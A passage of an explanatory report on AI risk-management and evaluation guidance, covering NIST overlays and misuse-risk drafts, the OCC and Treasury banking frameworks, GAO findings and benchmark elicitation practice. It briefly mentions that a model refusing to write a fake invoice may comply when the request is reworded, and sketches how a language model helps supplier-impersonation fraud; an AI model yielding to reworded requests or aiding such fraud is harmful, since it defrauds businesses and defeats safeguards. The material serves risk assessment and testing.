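Many of the catalogue's controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. Control AC-2, for example, includes a regular review of user accounts but leaves the frequency blank. Control AC-6, on least privilege, limits users and the programs acting for them to the access they need for their tasks. An overlay for AI assistants could fill the blank in AC-2 with "every month". For AC-6, it could specify that an assistant may open only the records of the customer who has logged in. The bank's engineers could build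 that rule, and an auditor could test it by logging in as one customer and asking about another.

Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) lists generative AI, predictive AI and agents among the subjects of the planned overlays. The overlay for agents could be especially useful because the AI RMF has a gap on agents' permissions. Security engineers have managed permissions for decades, and an overlay would let them apply that experience to agents.

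However, overlays have a narrower reach than profiles. An assistant can, for example, satisfy every access control and still misquote an overdraft charge. Federal agencies already work with SP 800-53, but a small company that has never used it would have to learn the catalogue before an overlay saved it any time.

### A profile for critical infrastructure

NIST has also begun a profile of the AI RMF for critical infrastructure. According to the April concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the profile is meant to guide operators towards specific practices and help them explain their requirements to developers and suppliers.

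The second aim could help buyers directly. A water company may know that a control system must fail safely but not how to write that into a contract for an AI product. Sheh and Stanley list needs that general guidance on chatbots would probably miss, including predictable behaviour, gradual rather than sudden loss of performance, and compatibility with old equipment. One of their examples is a plant-monitoring system whose operators watch for conditions outside its verified range.

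Some of these needs would restrict the choice of technology. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a strict requirement for deterministic behaviour (the same output from the same input) would exclude many of them from direct control of a plant, though they might still advise a human operator. The concept note does not settle such questions and contains no ranked outcomes yet. Sheh and Stanley asked the public for examples of use, points of confusion and gaps in existing guidance.

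### What US bank examiners look at

Banking has gone further than most sectors because examiners already inspect how banks manage risk. In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework with 16 components grouped into six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each belong to two pillars. The right-hand column below shows how an examiner might apply each pillar to the bank's assistant.

| Pillar | Components | Possible question about the assistant |
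|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Is it allowed to give tax advice? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens if a customer acts on a wrong answer? |
| Control | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Can it retrieve records before a customer logs in? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who receives the monthly error count? |
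| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Where do customers go if the bank switches it off? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Has anyone outside the project checked the tests? |

The OCC aims the framework mainly at generative AI and agents. For other AI models, it points examiners to its separate principles on model risk management.

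Under the framework's illustrative risk tiers, a bank may classify a system by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it, regardless of how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including whether a decision is reversible, how sensitive the data is and how broad the system's permissions are.

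By this reasoning, an assistant that only quotes the public price list belongs in a low tier. Access to account records would move it up, and the power to close accounts would move it up again, even if the underlying model stayed the same. Since the OCC offers its tiers only as illustrations, two banks could set the boundaries differently.

Human oversight can vary in the same way. The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene. If approving each of the assistant's 100,000 monthly conversations took one minute, the bank would need about ten full-time employees to do it. The bank could reasonably have staff monitor ordinary answers but require their approval for every account closure.

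The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and does not require banks to set a separate risk appetite for it. The bank can therefore count misquoted charges as a compliance risk and leaked records as an operational risk under its existing limits, without creating a parallel bureaucracy. But if each department sees only its own problems, the board may not notice that one unreliable supplier is causing problems in several categories. The framework covers reporting on concentrations, which could reveal the pattern, but the OCC does not ask banks to add up their AI risk.

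Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own guide. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The list a bank's examiners use may therefore depend on who supervises the bank.

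### The Treasury's 230 control objectives

In February 2026 the US Treasury released a version for banks, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, together with a lexicon of common AI terms. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) describes the framework as an adaptation and expansion of NIST's. The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, publishes it. Executives from more than 100 financial institutions took part in the wider project, as did regulators.

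The Cyber Risk Institute's FS AI RMF contains 230 control objectives, about three for every subcategory in NIST's AI RMF. A control objective states what a safeguard should achieve, so a bank may still have to choose the safeguard. The objectives cover governance, data, model development, validation, monitoring, third-party risk and consumer protection. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* explains that a matrix links the objectives to risk statements and to principles of trustworthy AI. An accompanying user guide contains background and a glossary.

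A bank first completes a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI, which determines which of the 230 controls it starts with. According to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, the matrix sorts the controls by stage of adoption, so a small bank with one pilot project can begin with a shorter list than a bank that uses AI throughout its lending.

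However, an organisation at an early stage of adoption can still face high risk. Suppose a small bank's only AI system is an agent that can transfer money. Under the OCC's principle, the agent needs strong controls because of what it could do. But if the questionnaire mostly measured how widely the bank used AI, the bank would look like a beginner and start with a short list of controls. It would be safer to plan the bank's overall programme around its stage of adoption and choose controls for each system based on the consequences of failure.

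### One requirement in three documents

The differences in detail are easiest to see where several documents deal with the same problem. The table compares how the AI RMF, the Berkeley profile and the OCC framework handle a system's purpose and the use of another company's model.

| Document | What the system is for | Models from other companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Understand and document the intended purposes, users, settings and relevant laws (MAP 1.1) | Have policies on third-party risk, map it for every component and manage it (GOVERN 6, MAP 4, MANAGE 3) |
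| Berkeley profile | Also identify foreseeable misuse and abuse, such as the production of illegal content | Divide risk work according to who has the information and ability to do it |
| OCC framework | Record what the system should and should not do, who may use it, which data and systems it may reach, what actions it may take, and when a person may need to review or suspend it | Record the model's origin, adapt validation to the bank's reliance on outside or frequently updated models, and reassess after material changes |

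Suppose the assistant's supplier replaces the underlying model overnight. A bank that follows only the AI RMF should have a policy on suppliers, but the outcomes in the table do not specify what should happen then. Under the Berkeley principle, the supplier checks the new model for dangerous abilities and the bank checks it against the price list. The OCC framework would also prompt the bank to assess the assistant again, because the replacement is probably a material change.

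The OCC's text is the most specific of the three and gives the bank a good description of a useful record. But almost every suggestion in it uses "may" or "could", and the OCC states that the text creates no enforceable standards, so the bank has no duty to keep such a record. None of the three passages specifies how many questions the bank should put to the new model, what score the model needs, or whether the old model has to stay in service until the new one passes.

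A control list could settle at least part of this. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, many of the Treasury framework's controls correspond to particular system behaviours, owners and evidence. For the replaced model, such a control might name the manager who approves each new version and require a test report before the changeover. The bank would still need to choose the test's pass mark.

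### How far frameworks map onto each other

A bank with customers in Europe may deal with the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act at once. Many consultants and standards bodies, including NIST, have published crosswalks, tables that match the provisions of one document to those of another. Crosswalks can save work because all three documents cover human oversight, risk assessment and record-keeping, so a single inventory of AI systems can serve all of them.

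Some writers go further and merge the provisions. Dhiman cites a scheme for intelligent transport systems that reduces the three documents to 12 unified controls, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 alone has 38 in its main annex. A shorter list is easier to manage, but each merged control has to cover several provisions whose requirements may differ slightly.

Dhiman argues that crosswalks can mislead because the documents they compare differ in ways that better vocabulary would not fix. The AI Act is binding, unlike the AI RMF and the ISO standard. The Act applies to AI systems and to the companies that supply or use them, while the AI RMF applies to the work of managing risk and the ISO standard to an organisation's management system. An ISO certificate can show that a bank has a sound process for reviewing its AI, but it does not establish that a particular credit-scoring system complies with the Act.

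The AI Act and the AI RMF also determine risk differently. Under the Act, a system's category depends largely on whether its intended purpose appears on a list. Assessing creditworthiness is on the list, so a bank's credit-scoring system is high-risk even if it makes very few errors in tests. Customer service is not on the list, so an assistant that can close accounts could fall outside the high-risk duties even though it might do damage. An organisation using the AI RMF would measure both systems in context and might rank them the other way round. A crosswalk that matched the Act's "high-risk" to the AI RMF's "high priority" would then be wrong about both systems.

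Dhiman proposes sharing the evidence but keeping the conclusions separate. The bank could store one set of test results for the credit-scoring system, then use it to answer questions about the law, certification and its own risk tolerance. This seems sensible, since a test result does not depend on which document the test was run for. But Dhiman acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the scheme in long-term field studies, so any savings remain unproven. The source texts will also keep changing. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, and NIST is still revising the AI RMF.

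### The box-ticking objection

Making statements easier to check also makes them easier to satisfy without reducing the risk. Dhiman reviews work that criticises the AI Act for relying too heavily on procedure and too little on continuing assessment of actual harm. The same criticism applies to voluntary lists. A bank could meet a control on pre-launch testing by asking its assistant 50 easy questions. Staff with 230 objectives to get through may also spend as much time on a missing signature as on a flaw that exposes customers' records.

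The law firm Lowenstein Sandler rejects this description of the Treasury framework. It calls the framework "not another governance checklist" because the controls come with owners and with evidence that should withstand an audit. This is a good answer to the concern that a bank will write a policy nobody follows, but a weaker answer to the test of 50 easy questions, which also has an owner and leaves evidence.

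The OCC reduces the problem in another way, by giving examiners considerations to weigh rather than a checklist. An experienced examiner can notice that the questions were too easy, but a less experienced one may not. Two examiners may also judge the same bank differently, which brings back the lack of comparability that control lists are meant to fix.

A better-written control would answer much of the objection. It could require that someone outside the project select the test questions from real customer complaints, and that the report state the error rate with its uncertainty. Staff could still treat these requirements as a checklist, but to meet them the bank would have to learn something about how its assistant behaves.

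## Identifying risks and estimating their size

A control can require a bank to test its AI assistant, but the bank first has to decide what to test for. It does this in the first half of a risk assessment, when it identifies risks and estimates their size.

### Listing the hazards

The quickest way to start identifying risks is to use an existing list. Researchers have published many taxonomies of AI risk, and *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza et al., 2026) compares several. One, the AI Risk Repository, sorts risks into seven domains, such as misinformation and human-computer interaction. Another covers only risks to society as a whole and has 13 categories, including warfare and irreversible change. A bank has little use for the warfare category, but the human-computer interaction domain might remind it that some customers will trust its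 AI assistant too much.

The AI Risk Repository also sorts risks by who or what causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and when it arises. These distinctions help split up entries that are too broad. For example, "The assistant discloses account details" could mean that a fraudster tricks it or that it confuses two customers with the same name. The bank would prevent these in different ways, so they need separate entries.

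Published lists are too general to include the bank's own weak points. To find those, the bank can hold a workshop with call-centre staff, fraud investigators and the engineers who connected the assistant to the account records. It helps if everyone writes down possible failures before the discussion starts, because groups tend to follow whoever speaks first.

Incident records add cases that the assessment team did not think of. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, collected some recent ones in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack with stolen passwords. The devices that the attacker reportedly broke into had weak passwords and no second login check. A bank should add AI-assisted attackers to its list of risks, but it should also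 note that this attacker got in through ordinary security lapses.

### NIST AI 800-1

NIST has drafted much more detailed guidance on this stage than the AI RMF contains, but only for one kind of risk. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), is mainly for companies that develop dual-use foundation models. These are large general-purpose models that perform very well at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public safety, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

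The draft covers deliberate misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks and the creation of sexual images of real people without their consent. It excludes accidents, so a misquoted bank charge is outside its scope. It has seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risk.
2. Plan to manage misuse risk.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.
4. Measure the misuse risk of deploying the model.
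5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse.
7. Disclose misuse risk management practices.

Each objective comes with practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and examples of records that would show what the developer did. This detail is much closer to implementation guidance than the AI RMF's one-line outcomes. The document is still voluntary, and developers may substitute other practices if they can explain why those work at least as well.

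NIST appears never to have finalised its guidelines for managing misuse risk. It published a first draft in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. In December 2025, the tracker Digital Policy Alert listed the guidelines as "processing consultation" in *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. In March 2026, NIST's web page for such documents, *Guidelines* (2024), still listed only the second draft.

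NIST has not explained the delay. One likely factor is that the draft takes its definition of a dual-use foundation model from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked days after the second draft appeared. ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal contracting, reported that NIST's planned control overlays for AI would still draw on the draft. CAISSI's November 2026 draft on measuring uplift, SP 2400-801, covers part of the same subject, and NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027.

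### From a hazard to a scenario

Nobody can estimate the size of a hazard like "criminals could use AI for fraud" without knowing which criminals, which fraud and how the AI would help them. AI 800-1 has two practices for working out these details, and both come before the developer trains the model.

In Practice 1.1, the developer studies "proxy models", similar models already in use, to forecast what the new model will be able to do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends collecting evidence on how often people misuse proxy models, how useful they are for harmful tasks and how well their safeguards work. If a weaker model already presents a risk, the developer should prioritize that risk. If the forecast is too uncertain to rule out a need for stronger mitigations, the developer should consider testing the new model more often during development.

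In Practice 1.2, the developer writes threat profiles. Each one identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how the model could help with each task, and the harm that would result. The method also works for fraud, although fraud is not one of the institute's main examples.

Suppose criminals try 200 times a year to trick a bank's business customers into paying a fake supplier, and each success costs $1 million. They find out who a company's suppliers are, pose as one of them, persuade an employee that the request is genuine, get the payment through the company's approval process and move the money before the bank can recall it. A language model can help most with the persuasion, because it can copy a supplier's writing style and answer an employee's questions convincingly. It is less useful for getting a second manager's signature or opening an account to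 receive the money.

One ability may need several profiles. The institute's example is software that finds security flaws automatically, which a criminal group and a hostile state would use differently. Developers should also record why they consider their list of profiles adequate and how they will update it. These records help reviewers, because a missing scenario is much harder to spot than a badly estimated one.

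### Marginal risk

In Practice 1.3, the developer estimates the likelihood and impact of each threat profile. The institute wants the estimate to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. NIST lists a clearer emphasis on marginal risk among the main changes in the second draft.

In the fraud example, four attempts a year (2%) succeed without AI, and six (3%) succeed with its help. The marginal risk from AI is therefore two extra successes a year, or $2 million. Attributing all six to AI would overstate its effect threefold, but the bank still has to plan for all six.

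This calculation assumes that the number of attempts stays at 200. The institute also tells developers to consider whether a model could make malicious activity cheaper or more frequent. If AI lets criminals make 300 attempts and 3% succeed, there are nine successes a year, five more than before. An assessor who looked only at the success rate would miss three of those five.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. The institute recommends comparing a model with the tools criminals already have, including existing AI models. This makes sense for a decision about one release, since withholding a model does little good if an equivalent is freely available. But suppose developers release ten models in turn, and each raises the success rate by a tenth of a percentage point over the one before. Each model adds only $200,000 a year, which every developer might consider tolerable, but together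 they add $2 million. To capture this cumulative increase, guidance could recommend two comparisons, one with the tools available today and one with either the tools available at a fixed date or no AI at all.

### Grids and quantitative models

Organisations that grade likelihood and severity separately often combine the two grades in a grid, where each cell gives a rating such as "medium" or "high". A team can grade dozens of hazards in an afternoon this way. A grid also avoids making a guess look like a measurement when the evidence supports only rough grades such as "rare" or "common".

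Each cell in a risk matrix, however, covers a wide range. If one likelihood band runs from one to ten events a year, two extra frauds and six extra frauds get the same rating, although six would cost $4 million more. Ratings also can't be added, so a board cannot tell whether five "medium" risks are worse than one "high" risk. If the guidance does not define the bands, two assessors may mean different things by "likely".

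A quantitative model instead breaks the scenario into steps and gives each one a probability. For the fraud, these might be:

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| An employee believes the request | 20% | 30% |
| The payment gets through the company's checks | 20% | 20% |
| The bank fails to recall the money | 50% | 50% |
| All three happen | 2% | 3% |

The table shows where AI changes the outcome and where a defence might work. If companies phoned their suppliers before paying and this halved the second probability, 1.5% of AI-assisted attempts would succeed. That is three a year, fewer than before the criminals had AI.

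It also exposes assumptions that people can challenge. For example, a message good enough to fool one employee may also fool the manager who approves the payment. If AI also raises the second probability, to 25%, the success rate is 3.75%, and there are 3.5 extra frauds a year instead of two. Fault trees work in the opposite direction, starting from the harm and tracing the combinations of causes that could produce it. Irigoyen and colleagues mention them among the methods researchers have applied to AI.

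The probabilities are hard to find. When there are few records, assessors can ask experts for estimates, a method known as expert elicitation. In a careful version, each expert privately gives low, central and high estimates with reasons, sees the other experts' reasons, and can then revise their own estimates. The organisers may also ask questions with known answers to find out which experts are overconfident.

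The organisation then has to combine the experts' estimates. Suppose three experts put the rise in the success rate at 0.2, 1 and 3 percentage points. The median is 1 point, or $2 million a year, while the mean is 1.4 points, or $2.8 million. Either method is reasonable, but an organisation that chooses between them after seeing the estimates can choose whichever result it prefers.

Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, raised this problem in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on the first draft of AI 800-1. They pointed out that the draft had no guidance on how to make risk estimates. They suggested that NIST specify whether estimates should be qualitative, quantitative or something in between, who should make them and how to combine them. In the second draft, NIST advises developers to consider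 both qualitative and quantitative assessments "if possible", but Practice 1.3 still does not cover who should make the estimates or how to combine them.

Estimating risks numerically does not automatically lead to better decisions. Irigoyen and colleagues found that current approaches to AI risk assessment are often theoretical or limited to one field, and not thoroughly tested across different kinds of organisation. A sensible compromise is to sort the full list of risks with a grid and build models only for the few whose size could change a decision.

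### Why the estimates are uncertain

The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that these methods are immature. It describes seven challenges in managing misuse risk, all of which would affect an estimate of AI's contribution to the fraud.

| Challenge | How it affects the fraud estimate |
|---|---|
| Foundation models are general-purpose | The developer may never have thought of supplier fraud |
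| The model is only one element of the risk | Payment checks may matter more than a convincing message |
| Relevant capabilities are hard to predict | Before training, nobody knows how persuasive the model will be |
| Threat actors are hard to imitate | Testers cannot defraud real companies to measure the success rate |
| Test results may not hold in the real world | Volunteers who suspect a trick may be more careful than a busy accounts clerk |
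| Evaluation may need scarce expertise | The developer may not employ anyone who has investigated fraud |
| Safeguards are often brittle, and methods for testing them are new | A model that refuses to write a fake invoice may comply if the criminal rewords the request |

Some of these challenges could make a risk look larger than it is. For example, a model might do well in a cheap test but be much less useful to a criminal in realistic conditions. Other challenges could make a risk look smaller than it is, as when testers have less time and money than a criminal gang. An assessor therefore cannot correct for them all by adding a safety margin in one direction.

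The institute's most practical response is to advise developers to record how past risk assessments of proxy models compare with those models' actual effects, where that information is available. If a developer predicted widespread fraud from its last model and little occurred, it has a reason to examine its assessment method before using it again.

The chemical, biological and cyber fields differ in their chains of tasks, existing barriers and available expertise. NIST therefore added two appendices to the second draft to help developers apply the general practices in these fields, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse. A third new appendix describes ways to measure misuse risk, which is part of test design.

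### What guidance should say about ranges

Given these difficulties, an assessor might be able to conclude only that AI raises the fraud success rate by between 0.2 and 3 percentage points. With 200 attempts a year, that means 0.4 to 6 extra successes, or $400,000 to $6 million in losses. If the report gave only the central estimate of $2 million, the board would not see that the top of the range is 15 times the bottom.

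AI 800-1 advises developers to recognise uncertainty and take it into account when communicating and using their assessments. This is good advice, but two organisations could follow it and still produce reports that nobody could compare, so guidance needs to be more specific on several points.

Assessors should have to explain what an estimated range means. For example, "0.2 to 3 points" could be the lowest and highest answers from a panel of experts, or an interval that the assessor is 90% sure contains the true value. A panel of three people who think alike would give a narrow range of answers even if they knew very little.

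The bank should also decide whether the central estimate or the upper end of the range has to meet its risk tolerance, because the AI RMF leaves this open. With a tolerance of $3 million a year, the fraud risk passes if the rule uses the central estimate but fails if it uses the upper end. The bank should choose its rule before it sees the estimate, or it will be tempted to choose the one that lets the project continue.

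Assessors also need a method for combining several uncertain inputs. Suppose there could be 100 to 400 attempts a year, and AI could raise each attempt's chance of success by 0.2 to 3 percentage points. Multiplying the two lowest values gives 0.2 extra successes a year, and multiplying the two highest gives 12, but both extremes may be very unlikely. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each input thousands of times and records the results, which shows how often losses exceed a given level. The answer still depends on the ranges people enter and on whether high values tend to occur together.

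Finally, the assessor should identify what would narrow the range. The bank's own fraud records would be of limited help. If AI has raised the success rate to 3%, and attempts succeed or fail independently, there is a 28% chance of four or fewer successes in a year, which would look like no change. If AI has had no effect, there is a 21% chance of six or more successes. The bank would learn faster by pooling records with other banks, or by testing how often employees believe AI-written requests.

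The range also matters for planning, the second objective of AI 800-1. Under Practice 2.1, the developer matches each worrying capability to mitigations and gives evidence that the mitigations will be adequate. Under Practice 2.2, it plans the staff, time and research this will take, how it will decide on deployment, and what it will do if later measurements show that the mitigations fall short. A developer who has seen only the central estimate of $2 million could easily have no plan for $6 million of harm.

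### What commenters wanted changed

Most of the published criticism concerns the first draft, and the institute acted on some of it. Schuett and colleagues wanted guidance on estimates, and they also wanted developers to check that their evaluations and estimates were valid. The second draft partly addresses validity with its comparisons between predictions and real-world effects.

They also found the scope unclear. By their count, developers had publicly released at least 180 models that met the definition's more measurable criteria, such as size, but it was open to interpretation whether a model performed well enough at dangerous tasks to count. They suggested listing kinds of model likely to be in or out of scope, and expecting more of developers whose models took the most computing power to train. The second draft keeps the executive order's definition, so a developer still has to judge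 whether the guidelines apply to its model.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, was more concerned with the order of the objectives. In its response to the first draft, it recommended arranging them by the stages of a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The institute kept seven objectives but added a diagram that links them to those stages.

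IAPS also recommended assessing a model both alone and with the tools it might have. Tools can greatly change a fraud estimate, because a criminal has to send each message that a text-only model writes, while a model with access to email and a phone line could contact hundreds of companies itself. The second draft recommends testing models during and after training, and also after they are integrated into a larger system.

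Industry's response was broadly favourable. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, called the first draft an important first step and particularly welcomed its clarity about the challenges. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations that promotes open AI development, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked for open and closed models to be treated separately, and for attention to systems in which misuse of one AI agent could spread to others. The second draft has more on open models. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy proposed five further changes, starting with risk thresholds.

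### What happened when federal agencies tried it

The best public evidence on how guidance affects risk assessments comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of assessments by US government agencies. President Biden's executive order gave the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. GAO examined all 17 assessments, which nine agencies had submitted by January 2024. They covered 16 sectors, such as energy and water, and one subsector.

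GAO compared each assessment with six basic activities drawn from federal guidance. None of the 17 fully addressed all six.

| Activity | Fully addressed (out of 17) | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | Two were incomplete, one of them lacking its sources and constraints |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | Nothing |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | Only one assessment gave the likelihood of harm |
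| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None had a measure combining likelihood and impact |
| Identify mitigation strategies | 16 | One had none |
| Match mitigations to risks | 0 | Seven did so partly and ten not at all |

The agencies described how their sectors used AI and suggested safeguards, but they did not estimate the risk levels that would connect the two. One assessment covered the risks of using AI to run communication networks and mentioned multiple strategies for keeping the networks reliable, but did not name the strategies. GAO considered the missing risk levels one reason no agency had fully matched its mitigations to its risks.

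Agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, the speed of change in AI and a lack of data. The guidance was also at fault. Most agencies had followed a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) template, which had sections for the method, uses, risks and mitigations, but no prompts to estimate likelihood, rate the level of risk or match mitigations to risks. Nearly all the assessments lacked these same three items, which suggests that the agencies mostly followed the template's prompts.

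Besides a better form, the agencies needed instructions on how to make estimates from scarce evidence and report the resulting range. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that coordinated the work, told GAO that there was little historical data. Without a method for estimating likelihood, an agency asked for it on a form might have written "low". That answer could have passed GAO's review, because GAO checked whether each element was present.

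In August 2024, CISA issued a new template that covered how to match mitigations to uses of AI and introduced percentages or rankings for risks. GAO found that the template still did not fully address likelihood or the level of risk. It recommended that DHS quickly update its guidance and template to close the remaining gaps, and share them with all the agencies. DHS agreed and expected to finish by 31 March 2025.

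In February 2026 the recommendation was still open, and GAO gave a new expected completion date of 31 March 2027. DHS attributed the delay to a wider federal review of infrastructure policy, which had paused the work. By then the executive order that required the assessments was no longer in force.

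## Testing AI systems: guidance on evaluation

The federal agencies that GAO reviewed attributed some gaps in their risk assessments to a lack of data. An organisation can produce some of the missing data by testing its AI system. Organisations often do this with an automated benchmark, in which software gives the system a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the results.

Suppose the bank writes 200 difficult questions about its charges, and the assistant answers 90% of them correctly. That score is evidence of low risk only if the questions test what customers rely on, staff ran the assistant in a way that showed its real ability, 200 questions are enough for a precise score, and customers' conversations resemble the test. Failing just one of these conditions can undermine the result. For example, the board would learn almost nothing about losses from a very precise score on questions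 that no customer asks.

Under the AI RMF, organisations choose their own test methods. In 2026 NIST published four documents that go into more detail. AI 800-2, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, is a draft on benchmarks for language models and agents. AI 800-3, which it summarised in *New Report*, is a report on statistics. AI 200-2, the subject of NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is a draft method for designing a whole set of tests (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). In November NIST added SP 2400-801, the draft on uplift.

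Government bodies from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, also work together on testing. Their group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, had "AI Safety Institutes" in its name until December 2025. Members met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In July, the network published fuller guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), mainly for third-party evaluators who run existing tests on language models.

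| Document | Status | The evaluator's task |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Draft; comments closed 31 March 2026 | Choose a benchmark that fits the purpose, run it, then analyse and report the results |
| AI 800-3 | Published February 2026 | Define which accuracy the score estimates, and calculate the uncertainty to match |
| AI 200-2 | Draft; comments closed 6 October 2026 | Build a set of tests around the organisation's own objectives |
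| SP 2400-801 | Draft; comments open until 22 February 2027 | Measure how much AI adds to what people can do |
| International Network's *Best Practice* | Published July 2026 | Select, run and debug automated tests |

### Deciding what to measure

NIST has observed that many evaluators do not state precisely what they have measured, much less whether the measurement is valid. The first part of AI 800-2 therefore covers setting objectives and selecting benchmarks. In the International Network's breakdown of this work, evaluators first write down why they are testing, since comparing two products requires a different test from assessing cyberattack risk. They then define the construct, the ability or concept they want to measure, and explain why the chosen tasks measure it.

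"Stating the correct charge for the customer's type of account, in English or Spanish" is a better construct for the bank's assistant than "knowledge of charges". It has two components, finding the charge and understanding the language, which the network recommends measuring separately. Otherwise the bank could mistake a language problem for a gap in the price list.

The network's next step is to survey existing benchmarks and, where possible, read some of the questions. Evaluators check whether a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models all score too highly for it to distinguish between them. They also consider contamination, where a model has seen the questions or their format in training and scores higher than it would on new ones. Public benchmarks are unlikely to contain the bank's own prices. The bank could use a public test of financial reasoning to shortlist models, but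 it would need evidence that models with higher scores on that test are also more accurate about its charges.

The network warns that automatic marking may lead evaluators to choose a construct because software can score it. For example, software can easily check whether the assistant quoted $35, but not whether a true but incomplete answer misled the customer. The network advises evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate marking.

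Evaluators often use a second language model to mark open-ended answers, and the network recommends comparing its marks with human judgements on a representative sample. Even small marking errors can distort the score. For example, if the marker accepts every correct answer but also passes one wrong answer in five, an assistant that is right 87.5% of the time will score 90%.

Even in widely used benchmarks, difficulty labels may not reflect how hard the questions are for language models. For AI 800-3, NIST analysed the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. One was GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions whose writers had labelled each question's difficulty. NIST used the models' answers to estimate each question's difficulty for the models, and found only a weak relationship with the writers' labels. The "expert" questions had about the same median difficulty as those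 labelled hard for undergraduates.

NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for models and for people, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. In either case, a developer could not assume that a model that fails the "expert" questions is safely below expert level. The finding concerns one benchmark, but evaluators could repeat the check on any test with difficulty labels.

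### Getting a system to show its ability

A model can fail a test because it misreads the format, refuses the question or has too little computing time to reason. Capability elicitation means adjusting the prompts and settings until the test measures ability at the relevant level. NIST calls this performance optimisation in AI 800-2.

How much effort evaluators should put into drawing out a model's abilities depends on the risk. For weapons or cyberattacks, they usually want to know the most a model can do, because a determined attacker will keep trying. For a bank's customer assistant, they want to know how it performs with the settings customers will get, because extra effort from a specialist would make it look better than it is.

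The number of attempts allowed per task can greatly change a test result. Under pass@k scoring, a model passes a task if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 30% of single attempts would pass 83% of the time with five independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). The five-attempt rate is suitable for assessing misuse by a hacker who can see at once whether an attack worked. The single-attempt rate is more relevant for a customer who asks about a fee, because the customer gets one answer and cannot tell whether it is right.

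The International Network recommends recording the following:

- **Sampling settings**, which control how much a model's answers vary. Some variation persists even at the setting that should remove it.
- **Reasoning effort**, because more effort usually improves results and costs more.
- **The company hosting the model**, because hosts can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.
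- **Safeguards**, including whether they were on and any attempt to get round them. (Testing the safeguards themselves is a separate task.)

The network also advises checking early results against published scores. A large difference may mean the evaluator is testing a degraded copy of the model.

Evaluators who try many prompts and report the best score can overestimate a system's accuracy. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors were unrelated, the best of them would score about 94% on 200 questions by luck. Evaluators should therefore tune prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. The network considers failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

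It suggests starting with two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. The sets must not overlap. The bank should also keep all questions about the same charge in the same set, since an assistant tuned on one question about overdraft fees has an advantage on a reworded version.

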